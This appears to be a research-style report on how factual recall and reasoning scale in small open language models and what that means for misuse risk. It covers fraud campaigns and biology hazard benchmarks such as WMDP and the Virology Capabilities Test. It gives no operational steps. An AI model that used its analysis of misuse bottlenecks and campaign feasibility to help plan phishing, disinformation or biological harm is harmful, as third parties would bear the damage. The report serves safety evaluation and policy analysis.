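quality = σ(1.48 × log10 P + 0.46 × log10 S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest in the middle. Smith and colleagues explain the shape by comparing a fact to a signal in noise. A model has to represent far more facts than it can store separately, so the facts overlap and interfere. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The model recalls the fact when its signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

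The formula gives these values for three sizes of model:

| Published works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

An 8-billion-parameter model should do about as well on a topic with a million published works as a 30-billion-parameter model does on a topic with 10,000. A model one-tenth the size of another would need a topic with about 1,600 times as many published works to do equally well. Gu and colleagues found a factor of only about 14, but they counted how often a text repeats the same fact. New papers on a topic mostly add facts instead of repeating old ones, so the literature has to grow far more to have the same effect.

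These figures are averages and can be far from a particular model's result. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23. The test also probably underestimates a model's knowledge of a subject, because a model might be able to describe how a truss bridge spreads its load without being able to cite a paper on it.

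The real papers that small models recall tend to be famous. Those that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those cited correctly by the 405-billion-parameter version. Below a certain size, models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different dates.

A small model can know a well-documented specialty and still fail almost every question about obscure towns. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands bridge engineering therefore has to ask about bridge engineering, with some questions from textbooks and others from rarely cited papers. Developers can also look at the training text, which outsiders rarely have. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that predicts, before training, how well a model of a given size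 will retain facts from its training text.

### Refusals hide knowledge and guesses inflate it

Li's test gives the same mark to a model that refuses to answer as to one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions and scored 51% overall, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored 73% overall. Li thinks most of the gap in scores comes from refusals, though the test can't prove that the newer model still holds the facts.

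An open-weight example is Hermes 3, a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters. It scored like a model with 22 billion, mainly because it declined most of the harder questions. In tier 5 it got 7% right and almost none wrong. Smith and colleagues asked for references without giving the option to decline. They found that the papers a Hermes version of the same Llama model could recall had a median of just 589 citations, fewer than for the original. Hermes 3's score therefore greatly understates what its weights hold.

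Guessing has the opposite effect. SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters from the AI company Hugging Face, scored 18% in tier 7, close to GPT-5.5's 20%. A model that small is very unlikely to have stored facts that none of the six reference models could recall. Half of the tier 7 questions ask for a computer scientist's field and an example of their work, and a model that names the right field without an example gets half a mark. Lucky guesses at the field probably account for much of the score. Overall, the line gave an estimate of about five times SmolLM2-360M's true size.

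Hidden knowledge is the more serious error for a safety judgement, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Guessing usually makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so a low score from a model that always answers is strong evidence that it doesn't know the facts. Evaluators can distinguish the two errors by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a public record of how 170 models answered Li's questions, counts refusals as wrong, so its users can't tell the two errors apart.

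Evaluators can also vary the wording of their prompts. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes prompts that make models more or less likely to answer factual questions. Running the same quiz with several such prompts would show how much of a low score comes from the model declining to answer. Evaluators can also state a fact and ask whether it is correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recent GPT and Gemini models never refused to check a fact, although several of them sometimes refused to supply one. However, a model that has stored none of the facts will still get about half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing.

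### What small open models score

Li's results distinguish errors from refusals in current small models. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions the model got right and the second is the share it got wrong. Most of the rest are refusals. gpt-oss and the two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had reasoning switched on.

| Model | Total parameters | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
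|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 97% / 3% | 84% / 16% | 49% / 49% | 17% / 79% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 98% / 1% | 62% / 34% | 35% / 53% | 10% / 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 95% / 4% | 64% / 35% | 26% / 69% | 7% / 89% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 15 billion | 96% / 4% | 62% / 34% | 26% / 66% | 10% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 95% / 3% | 68% / 29% | 28% / 63% | 8% / 75% |
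| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 97% / 3% | 64% / 34% | 34% / 64% | 9% / 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% / 3% | 51% / 12% | 26% / 12% | 3% / 3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 80% / 20% | 17% / 83% | 6% / 94% | 6% / 94% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | secret | 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 96% / 4% | 95% / 4% |

The models with 8 billion parameters or more recall nearly all the facts in tier 2, such as who composed the *Enigma Variations*. They also recall at least half of tier 3, even though the reference model with 7.6 billion parameters failed those questions when Li sorted them. Models of similar size evidently store different facts, so one small model's failure on a question doesn't mean that others will fail too.

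On tier 5 questions, no small model in the table gets more than 17% right, while GPT-5.5 gets 95%. This directly supports the claim that small models lack rare facts. Most of them also answer anyway, and their answers are usually false. For every tier 5 question that gpt-oss-20b gets right, it gets about 13 wrong. Anyone relying on such a model for obscure facts would have to check each one elsewhere.

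Llama 3.1 8B's score is harder to interpret. The model refused roughly nine in ten of the tier 5 questions, so its score alone doesn't rule out that it knows many of the answers. Ministral 8B, which is the same size and nearly always answers, got only 9% right, which suggests that Llama doesn't know many of them either. No such comparison is needed for gpt-oss-20b, which left so few questions unanswered that answering them all correctly would raise its score by only a few points.

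Results for the same model can also vary widely between tests. Qwen3 8B scored 42% on Li's questions, the score the line predicts for a model with 14 billion parameters. When Smith and colleagues asked it for scholarly references, their average quality was only 0.05, and the model listed "Smith" as an author in all 24 topics. Li tested it with reasoning on, and Smith and colleagues with reasoning off, but reasoning adds only about two points on average to scores on Li's test. The more likely explanation is that the model learned many general facts and very few bibliographic details. Neither score is a safe basis for predicting how much it knows about other subjects.

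## Measuring how much reasoning fits in a small model

Small open models recall few rare facts, but a person who can find the facts elsewhere may only need a model that reasons well about them. Evaluators can test reasoning with problems in maths, logic or coding. The scores are hard to compare across models of different sizes because larger models usually do better, and a score alone doesn't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

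Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, separate the two with a ratio:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Xiao and colleagues divide effective size by actual size to get what they call capability density. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Most of their five tests involve reasoning or coding, so "reasoning density" is also a fair name, although one test depends heavily on knowledge.

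The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, meaning that a reference model less than one-tenth their size could match them. MiniCPM-3-4B, a Chinese model from 2024, had a density of about 3.

### Finding the effective size

Training large reference models is expensive, so Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, and extrapolated from them. Most of these models did no better than random guessing on the tests, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate. The researchers therefore used loss, an intermediate quantity that is low when a model gives the correct worked answer a high probability. Loss falls steadily as models improve, even while they are too weak to answer any questions.

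They first fitted a formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

The other four letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Next they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from its loss, using stronger models with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. The curve stays near the score for guessing at high loss and levels off near the top score at low loss. A curve fitted only to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

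To find a model's effective size, they use the curve to convert the model's score into a loss, then use the formula to convert that loss into the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach it. They assume the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

This method becomes unreliable for very strong models. The reference model's loss can't fall below b × D^(−β), the part that comes from its limited training text, however large the model is. Close to that floor, a slightly better score corresponds to a far larger reference model. Below it, no reference model could match the score, so the effective size is undefined.

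### How fast density has grown

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight models and fitted a line to the highest values over time. The maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

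A year contains about 3.4 of these 3.5-month periods, so density would rise by a factor of 2^3.4, or roughly 11. A new 8-billion-parameter model would do as well on the tests as an 86-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. One pair of real models shows a similar pace. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral 7B, which came out four months earlier and has about three times as many parameters.

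Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over a year. If density doubles every 3.3 months instead of every 3.5, the 86 billion parameters become 99 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, density grew more slowly before the release of ChatGPT, doubling every five months or slightly less. At that rate, the new model would match one with 46 billion parameters.

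The scores may also partly reflect remembered answers, because training data may contain the test questions or close imitations of them. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this contamination by testing models before fine-tuning, but the problem remains because many developers now include fine-tuning examples in the main training too. The researchers also preferred scores from developers' own reports where these existed.

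Xiao and colleagues note that other tests could give a different rate. Two of their five tests cover coding, one covers maths, one covers logic and the last is MMLU. Their line also follows the densest model at each date, so a typical small model will fall below it.

Contamination probably makes the growth look too fast, but the study also leaves out a real source of improvement, which is the training that teaches many current models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Xiao and colleagues tested models without this training and suggest that future measures of density should count the computation a model uses instead of its parameters.

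Much of the growth came from more and cleaner training text. The first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the imaginary reference model is always trained on 1 trillion. The cause of the growth doesn't change how capable an existing model is, but it matters for forecasts because developers can't keep finding ten times as much good text.

Among the distilled or trimmed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from. This is fewer than one might expect from Goedecke's explanation of why students learn so much from a teacher's probabilities, which suggests that distilled models should be unusually dense. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the other models too briefly.

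### Whether factual recall has kept pace

If factual recall improved at the same rate as reasoning, the limits on what small models know would soon stop mattering. Li tested whether it does, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li fitted their scores on the factual questions to size and release date to measure how much scores rise each month among models of the same size.

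In this fit, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain those 4.5 points in that time, or 1.29 points a month. They actually gained 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true gain may be zero.

Li's line gives a score of 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters. A year of growth at the Densing Law's rate would raise that to 54%, the line's score for 80 billion parameters. The measured rate would raise it to only 40%, the score for about 10 billion. Even the top of the interval would raise it to only about 43%, the score for roughly 14 billion.

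Li also calculated monthly gains on four well-known tests, using scores that developers had published. The last column of this table multiplies each rate by 12:

| Test | What it mainly requires | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | recall | 10 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Li's factual questions | recall | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | knowledge and some reasoning | 30 | 0.58 | 7 |
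| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning and knowledge | 30 | 1.99 | 24 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster scores have risen. At the GPQA Diamond rate, if an 8-billion-parameter model scores 50%, a new model of the same size would score about 74% a year later. The trend can't stay linear for long, because a second year would bring the score to 98%.

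The figures for the published tests are less reliable than those for Li's own questions. Developers choose which scores to publish, and they rarely publish any for very weak models. Contamination could also explain part of the rise. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, though it agrees with the result from the much larger sample.

Li describes the result as a falsification of the Densing Law, but it mainly shows where the law stops applying. Xiao and colleagues never tested recall of obscure facts, and scores on GPQA Diamond rose quickly, as their law would predict. Li also compares the average trend among the models tested with a law about the best models. Some developers may have improved factual recall faster than average, but the gap is tenfold, so they could have done so without closing it.

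The trend also stayed flat in the outside check of Li's first version, even when the researchers allowed for differences between developers and between model families, or removed the open models Li had used to sort the questions.

Still, the flat trend applies to general knowledge. A developer can favour one field in the training text, so safety assessors can't assume that a new small model knows no more about a particular science than last year's did.

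### Repeating the same computation

Comparisons over time don't show why reasoning improved, because developers changed many things at once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that changed only the amount of computation. An ordinary transformer passes each word through its stack of layers once, while a looped model passes it through the same stack several times, so that each pass can build on the results of the last. Four passes take about four times as much computation as one but need no extra layers.

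Zhu and colleagues measured how much knowledge models store by repeating Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 people, showing each biography 1,000 times. Ordinary models and models that ran their layers four times both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

For reasoning, they used nested arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23, much as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. For example, (5 × 6) + 4 is 34, which becomes 11. The models had to give the answer immediately, without writing out any steps. These are the results for the longest problems, which contained 24 operations:

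| Layers in the model | Accuracy with one pass | Accuracy when looped | Number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% | 6 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% | 4 |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% | 2 |
| 12 | 34.8% | not looped | 1 |

Each looped model does as much computation as the 12-layer model. The three-layer version stores only a quarter as many layers, yet it did far better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model has to learn a procedure only once, while an ordinary model has to learn it again in each layer that needs it.

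They then trained two full-scale looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. After further training to write out its reasoning, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 71.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in maths and science, compared with 73.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 76.4%, slightly above Qwen3-8B's 75.3%. On BeyondAIME, a difficult maths test designed to resist contamination, the larger Ouro model scored 39% and Qwen3-8B scored 38%.

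At 2 bits per parameter, the larger Ouro model could store about 5 billion bits of facts, roughly a third of the 16 billion that Qwen3-8B could store, yet the two are about equally good at competition maths. Looping may not fully explain this, because Ouro and Qwen3 also had different training data. The small experiments are better evidence about the cause, but they don't directly measure how much the full-scale models store.

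Users also cannot keep improving a looped model by adding passes. Zhu and colleagues trained the Ouro models with four passes. When they ran them with eight, the smaller model's OlympiadBench score fell to 66.8% and the larger model's to 39.3%.

Looping is a problem for safety rules based on parameter count, because the count doesn't include how many times a model uses each parameter. Mixture-of-experts models instead add room for facts with little extra computation per word. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore have very different balances of memory and reasoning.

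### Reasoning can bring back stored facts

Reasoning affects how many of its stored facts a model can state, even though the experiments with looped models make storage and reasoning look independent. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Because the weights are the same in both modes, any difference between them must come from how well the model uses what it has stored.

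The researchers asked three models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. Most ask for a single fact and don't require working anything out. Each model answered every question up to 100 times, and the researchers counted how many questions it got right at least once. Reasoning raised this number for all three models on both sets. For Qwen3-32B, the smallest model, it nearly doubled the number on SimpleQA Verified when the model had many attempts.

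Li found a much smaller effect, with reasoning adding an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off. It helped in 18 pairs, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Li attributes many of the losses to models refusing more often when they reason. The gains were largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones, as one would expect if reasoning helps models recall stored facts but can't create new ones.

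The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Li scored one answer to each question. With 100 attempts, a model that gives the right answer one time in 20 has a 99% chance of giving it at least once. The measure therefore detects stored facts well, but the extra recall is useful only to someone who can check the answers, because a user who sees 100 answers for a bridge's opening year doesn't know which to believe.

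Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons for the improvement. One is more computation. They replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Although this text contained no information, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 21% to 26% on SimpleQA Verified and from 46% to 55% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens.

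The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find, as remembering a bridge's engineer might help someone recall the year it opened. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. These facts alone recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when the model had many attempts. But when a model made up facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

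The weakest of the three models gained most from reasoning, which might mean that small models hold many facts they can't normally state. But Gekhman and colleagues measured the gain as a percentage of the score without reasoning, so the same number of extra correct answers looks larger for a model that started with a low score. Their smallest model also has 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model may behave differently.

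To measure the most a model can recall, an evaluator should turn reasoning on and ask each question several times, because a model that gives a wrong quick answer may still have the fact stored. The evaluator also has to allow for lucky guesses. If a founding year could be any of 500 years, 100 random guesses have about an 18% chance of including the right one.

### Working facts out instead of storing them

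Reasoning can also reduce the number of facts a model needs to store. An engineer can use one formula and a few properties of the material to calculate how far any beam will bend, so they don't need to memorise the answer for each one. Wang and colleagues include this in their theory of imperfect memory by assuming that each stored fact answers c different questions.

In their earlier example, a memory of 160 bits could hold 48 independent facts without error, each with 10 possible answers. If each fact also settles nine others, the same memory can answer 480 questions perfectly. With more facts than that, errors appear, and the lowest possible error rate over all questions becomes:

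(cM ÷ N) × D* + (1 − cM ÷ N) × (1 − 1 ÷ K)

This is the earlier formula for unrelated facts with M replaced by cM, because each fact now covers c questions. M now counts only the independent facts seen in training, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

Suppose training covers 2,500 of 5,000 questions and the memory still has 160 bits. If all 2,500 answers are independent, each gets 0.064 bits, and even an ideal memory will get 80% of them wrong. If they follow from 250 basic facts, each fact gets 0.64 bits, and the error rate falls to 53%. The same memory then produces about 1,170 correct answers instead of about 500.

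Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught facts to real language models. Recall broke down later when many questions depended on a few basic facts than when every answer was independent. However, the formula assumes that the model already knows how to get from each basic fact to the others and never makes a mistake. The models Lu and colleagues trained often failed to save room this way.

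The saving also depends on the subject. Knowing when one bridge opened doesn't help with the opening year of another, so Li's questions show almost none of this saving. In a subject with strong general principles, a small model may answer many questions whose answers it never stored. A factual quiz would then underestimate how useful the model is, even if it correctly measured how many isolated facts the model holds.

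### Reasoning still needs something to work on

A model that reasons well is still limited by its knowledge of the subject. Zhu and colleagues found that extra passes helped much more in MMLU subjects where questions depend on reasoning than in those where they depend on knowledge.

A model needs more stored knowledge when an answer depends on several facts. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on invented relationships between people and asked questions that combined three of them. A simpler question, with two links, would be "Who is the teacher of A's instructor?" Looped models needed fewer examples than ordinary models to learn to answer these questions, but looping can't supply a relationship that the model hasn't stored.

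If a model knows each fact with probability p, independently of the others, it will know all the facts needed for a three-fact question with probability p³. On Li's test, gpt-oss-20b got 64% of tier 3 questions right, so, roughly estimated, it would know all the facts needed for about 26% of questions that combine three tier 3 facts. It got 7% of tier 5 questions right, which lowers the figure to about 0.03% for questions that combine three tier 5 facts. GPT-5.5 got 95% of tier 5 questions right and would know all three facts for 86% of those combined questions.

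The small model will usually do better than this on real questions, because a model that knows one fact about a subject is more likely to know others, and there may be more than one way to reach an answer. The calculation also assumes that the model works from memory alone. If someone gives gpt-oss-20b two of the three tier 5 facts, its chance of having the full set rises from 0.03% to 7%. If it is given all three, it only has to combine them correctly.

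## Working out what a misuse requires

Whether a weak memory limits the harm a model can do depends on what a person would need from it. An evaluator can divide any project into five demands: common facts, long-tail facts (those that few documents state), reasoning, practical skill and materials. Restoring a rare vintage car involves all five:

| Demand | Example from the car | Where else a person could get it | What a small model can offer |
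|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | How a four-stroke engine works | Any textbook or search engine | Most of them, from memory |
| Long-tail facts | The valve clearance of one rare engine | A specialist manual or a collector | Few, mixed with wrong answers |
| Reasoning | Why the engine overheats only on hills | A good mechanic | A lot, and more each year |
| Practical skill | Fitting a piston ring without breaking it | Practice, or a teacher | Advice only |
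| Materials | Spare parts and a hoist | Suppliers | Advice only |

A small model's poor memory limits a misuse only if the misuse needs long-tail facts and the person has no easier way to get them. Even then, the other demands determine how much difference the facts make. Suppose a restorer has a 90% chance of meeting the demand for common facts, 50% for long-tail facts, 60% for reasoning, 30% for practical skill and 50% for materials. If the restorer must meet all five demands and they are independent, the chance of success is the product, about 4%. A model that supplied every long-tail fact would double that to 8%. A model with perfect reasoning but no long-tail facts would raise it from 4% to nearly 7%. In general, meeting a demand in full multiplies the chance of success by 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that the person would have met it anyway.

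In practice, these demands overlap, since good reasoning can sometimes make up for a missing fact. But the calculation shows why an evaluator has to identify which demand holds people back, which differs from person to person. A professional restorer, for example, already has the skill and the workshop, and may lack only one obscure measurement.

### Fraud and disinformation need few rare facts

Writing a convincing fake email from a manager takes fluent language and a few details that are probably on the company's website. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, examines how much computing power this kind of misuse takes. It defines small models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

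Puri first collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests, which cover skills such as following instructions, maths and scientific reasoning. The best model averaged 52%. The size a model needed to average 35%, a middling score, fell about tenfold in a year, close to the elevenfold yearly rise in density that Xiao and colleagues' trend implies.

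Puri then simulated four campaigns based on real events: a phishing attack that sends up to 25,000 emails to one company's staff, a network of bot accounts that posts up to 100,000 political messages, a phone scam in which a cloned voice has to reply within two seconds, and a blackmail scheme that produces up to 150,000 fake nude images. Even at the top of Puri's ranges, each of the two text campaigns needed fewer than 10 tokens a second. One older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

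Governments could not easily prevent such campaigns by restricting computing power, because legitimate work often needs more of it than the campaigns do. Puri estimates that the computing power used for one biomedical research project could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

The simulation shows that the campaigns are affordable, but not that they would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, and that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the leaderboard's tests. Puri does cite some evidence of quality, an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. The phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary email accounts, which the model doesn't supply. The blackmail scheme uses an image generator,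 so it provides little evidence about language models.

Still, none of the four campaigns calls for obscure facts, so a small model's poor memory offers almost no protection against them.

### What the biology tests measure

Biology is a harder case because it involves all five demands. The two tests that developers most often cite for a model's knowledge of hazardous biology measure different things.

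The first is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The developers left out anything that experts judged sensitive. Instead, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it.

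Small models do well on the biology questions. Li and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 65.5% and one with 34 billion scored 76.3%. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78.1% for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and between 83% and 86% for three larger open models, one of which has 480 billion parameters. After the correction for guessing, these scores suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer at most about 54% of the questions without guessing, the coding model 71% and the larger models 77% to 81%.

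The gap between small and large models is much narrower on WMDP than on the obscure questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which GPT-5.5 could mostly answer and small models mostly couldn't. Most WMDP questions therefore seem either to test facts common enough for small models to learn or to be partly answerable by reasoning. Li and colleagues note that a person with little skill could find some of the material through routine online searches.

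There is little sign that the sensitive questions are harder for small models. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. When they gave these to the same two models, each scored about as well as on the public test, so hazardous facts are not always rare.

A high WMDP score is also a poor sign of expertise. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, human experts score about 60% and OpenAI's o1 model about 87%. If those figures are comparable with the ones above, a 7-billion-parameter model outscored the experts in early 2024, although few people would have considered it a better biologist. AI Frontiers explains that the test focuses on theory.

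The second test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Its developer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, calls it a benchmark of tacit knowledge. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question in the current version lists four to ten statements, and a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The full test has 279 questions, of which 107 use only text.

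Guessing rarely works in this format. A question with four statements has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers, and one with ten has 1,024. But the format also makes scores hard to interpret, because one mistake turns a nearly perfect answer into a wrong one. If a model judges each statement correctly 70% of the time, and the judgements are independent, it will get 8% of seven-statement questions right. With 80% accuracy per statement, it will get 21% right, and with 90%, 48%. A modest improvement in knowledge or reasoning can therefore more than double the score.

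Reflection AI used the VCT and three other SecureBio tests on Beam, its open model with 501 billion parameters:

| Test | What it asks about | Answer format | Expert reference score | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Select all correct statements | 33% | 48.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | Virology methods and troubleshooting | Select all correct statements | 21.1% | 52% |
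| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | Select all correct statements | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Research scenarios that need rare expert knowledge | Written answer | 14% | 37.9% |

All 13 open models that Reflection AI compared on the Human Pathogen test scored between 48.3% and 61%. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, has about a quarter of Beam's parameters, so size isn't the only thing that affects scores on these tests. However, 120 billion parameters is four times the cutoff for a small model.

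### Reading a small model's score

It is unclear whether the VCT rewards memory or reasoning. Meta lists it as a test of "formal and tacit" knowledge and uses other tests for experimental design. But a model can solve a troubleshooting question either by remembering a report of the same failure or by working out the cause from general principles. A small model is more likely to manage it by working out the cause.

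A low VCT score can therefore mean that a small model lacks facts, reasons poorly or makes one small error in most of its answers. It can also mean that the model refused to answer, since Reflection AI counts a VCT refusal as a wrong answer. Rerunning the questions with the relevant facts supplied would help separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning. To identify near misses, evaluators can also count how many statements a person would have to add or remove to correct each answer, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

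Li and colleagues consider a low WMDP score more informative than a high one, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help much with misuse. That holds only while the model has no other source of facts. They also point out that a model with a high score may not reason well enough to combine what it knows. This was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, because small models have improved fastest at reasoning.

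Contamination is also a problem for public tests, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that it can inflate scores. WMDP has been public since 2024, so recent models may well have trained on its questions. SecureBio's tests are private, which reduces the risk.

Meta's assessment also shows that a developer's conclusion may depend little on a model's size. Meta released its coding model because the model did no better than larger ones already available, and did not argue that 32 billion parameters were too few to be dangerous. Its testers assumed that an attacker would not be an AI expert, so they did not retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities.

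### Whether written information is enough

Even if a model answered every question on these tests correctly, a person who followed its advice might still fail in the laboratory, because reading instructions doesn't give anyone the manual skill to carry them out. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, traces the general idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends partly on know-how that people absorb through practice and tradition.

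Many people have found the importance of tacit knowledge reassuring. If most people are held back by a lack of it, a model that supplies text changes little, whatever its size. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research, found much of it speculative, and concluded that the language models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the reassurance is false because what looks like tacit knowledge is mostly a set of separate abilities that people can describe. Once somebody has written a trick down, a model can pass it on.

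Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, relied heavily on online sources, and had to solve many practical problems. They consider his chemical work more complex than the laboratory techniques that biologists use with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory process relevant to dangerous viruses, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

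Both pieces of evidence are inconclusive. The bomber's case shows that an untrained person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. Chemistry also differs from work with living cells, which can die for reasons that are hard to see. Judging a model's instructions to be accurate doesn't test whether a beginner can follow them. The evidence is even weaker for small models, because the only one of the three models with a published size, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than 13 times as many parameters as the largest model that counts as small here.

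In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak made a more detailed case on behalf of SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that nobody has yet written down, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. They also order laboratory skills by how long it takes to learn them. A beginner can learn manual techniques such as measuring small volumes in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a written procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

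Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. But most of those students had teachers and equipped laboratories, so the figures don't show how quickly someone could learn alone.

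Their argument raises the estimate of how many people could cause harm, but not necessarily of how much AI adds. If beginners can learn basic skills from videos and textbooks, a model provides little uplift there. It could add more where learning takes years, by helping a person diagnose failures. Diagnosis takes reasoning and details that may appear in one obscure paper or in no document at all. A large model has an advantage with details from obscure papers because it can store more facts, but that extra capacity doesn't directly help with knowledge that nobody has written down.

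### A laboratory trial with beginners

Experiments with people provide better evidence than either argument. In the largest, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

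The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for a hazardous project, from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

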